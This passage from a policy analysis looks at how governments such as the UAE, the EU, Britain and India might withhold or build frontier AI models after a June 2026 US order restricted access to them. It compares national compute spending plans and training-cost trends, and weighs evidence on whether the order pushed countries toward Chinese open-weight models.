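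The United Arab Emirates has published the weights of its Falcon models. It has also accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. If it built a much stronger model, the United States might therefore require it to keep the model from China, whatever the Emirati government preferred.

India, Japan and South Korea have so far behaved mainly as customers. Modi's call for access doesn't commit India to sharing a model of its own. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to manage safety risks, but it doesn't regulate which foreigners may use them. It is unclear whether any of the three would withhold a leading model.

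European law comes closer. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act lets the bloc's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, under published rules. Article 93 of the Act also lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whether French or American. Unlike Lutnick, who was keeping a model from foreigners, the Commission would be protecting Europeans from one, because its power covers the European market.

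These governments have withheld other technologies. The Dutch government has for years kept ASML from selling China its best machines for printing advanced chips. Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since 2023. Both acted under American pressure, but Britain and France began requiring export licences for some quantum computers in 2024, before anyone had a clearly dangerous one. These governments would therefore quite likely at least consider controls on a decisive AI model, though we can't infer from these controls whether they would cut off allies or stop selling hosted access.

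### What the announced plans can buy

Many governments say they will build their own AI to avoid a repeat of what happened in June. The table shows the main plans, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe them.

| Country or bloc | Plans and spending | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; a planned 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions |
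| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned; a target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American rules on the technology |
| EU | A target of €200 billion; four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; expensive electricity |
| Britain | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | American frontier models |
| India | Models for Indian languages; a supercomputer paid for by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |
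| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing, as a fallback | Global supply chains |

The totals are large, but competitors have more computing power. Five European gigafactories would together have about 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 SpaceXAI already has at its Colossus 2 site. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. In a June research note, Clemens Fuest, head of the German research institute ifo, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5%, according to DW.

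The frontier also keeps advancing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better methods roughly every eight months halve the computing needed to reach a given level. If today's best model cost $500 million to train, then on these trends next year's best would cost $1.75 billion. Matching today's model next year would cost about $180 million, roughly a tenth of that.

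A country that could spend only $50 million would have to wait for the cost to fall tenfold, which would take a little over two years at that rate. Better chips would shorten the wait, and a lack of experienced staff would lengthen it. Other companies would have sold equivalent models long before then, so the country's model would be a useful fallback but not worth withholding.

Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion. They think no state outside the two producers is on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and that trying would take money from better uses. A country can run open-weight models on its own computers for government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting such a model to a national language costs less than $10 million. These measures would have kept basic services running in June, though with weaker models.

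The specialists quoted by The Decoder disagree about whether to settle for this. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment like the one that created a rival to Boeing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access by contract, tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's plan fits the cost figures better, but it depends on the United States keeping its word. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that relying on open weights is also risky, because companies may stop releasing them.

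### Declarations and actual use

Critics of the order often say that it drove other countries to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. Some European politicians did make public statements in response. Geert Wilders, leader of the Dutch far right, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should speed up work on its own models. Anne Le Hénanff, the French AI minister, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence.

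Much of the supporting evidence predates the order. The European Parliament had already replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved Microsoft off some public systems, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Neither change involved a frontier model. The European Commission had also presented its technological sovereignty plan before Lutnick wrote his letter. The order may have made such plans easier to fund. Macron's promise of extra money is the clearest example, though it is still only a promise.

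The evidence also does not show that the order pushed customers towards Chinese models. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, while Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says only that countries may turn to Chinese ones. RUSI offers firmer facts, including that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. But RUSI was writing within days of the order, so these facts, like OpenRouter's traffic figures, describe a trend that was already under way. To show that the order changed what people use, someone would have to find customers who left American models after 12 June and did not return when Fable 5 came back.

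Restriction can also bring a country closer to the state that imposes it. In June, Britain, France and the EU first asked Washington for access, and the UAE had earlier accepted American conditions to get chips. Europe did eventually build Galileo because it could not rely on GPS, but the requirements for a navigation signal stay the same, whereas by the time a country matches Mythos, the leading models will be more capable.

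Governments that choose Chinese open-weight models instead can keep the copies they have, though Beijing could restrict later versions. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Washington might also restrict these models, after reports in July that it was considering doing so. They advise governments to store the weights in their own countries, with enough computing power to run them, and to practise switching to them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a ministry that downloads the weights would also need to buy the hardware to use the model as a fallback.
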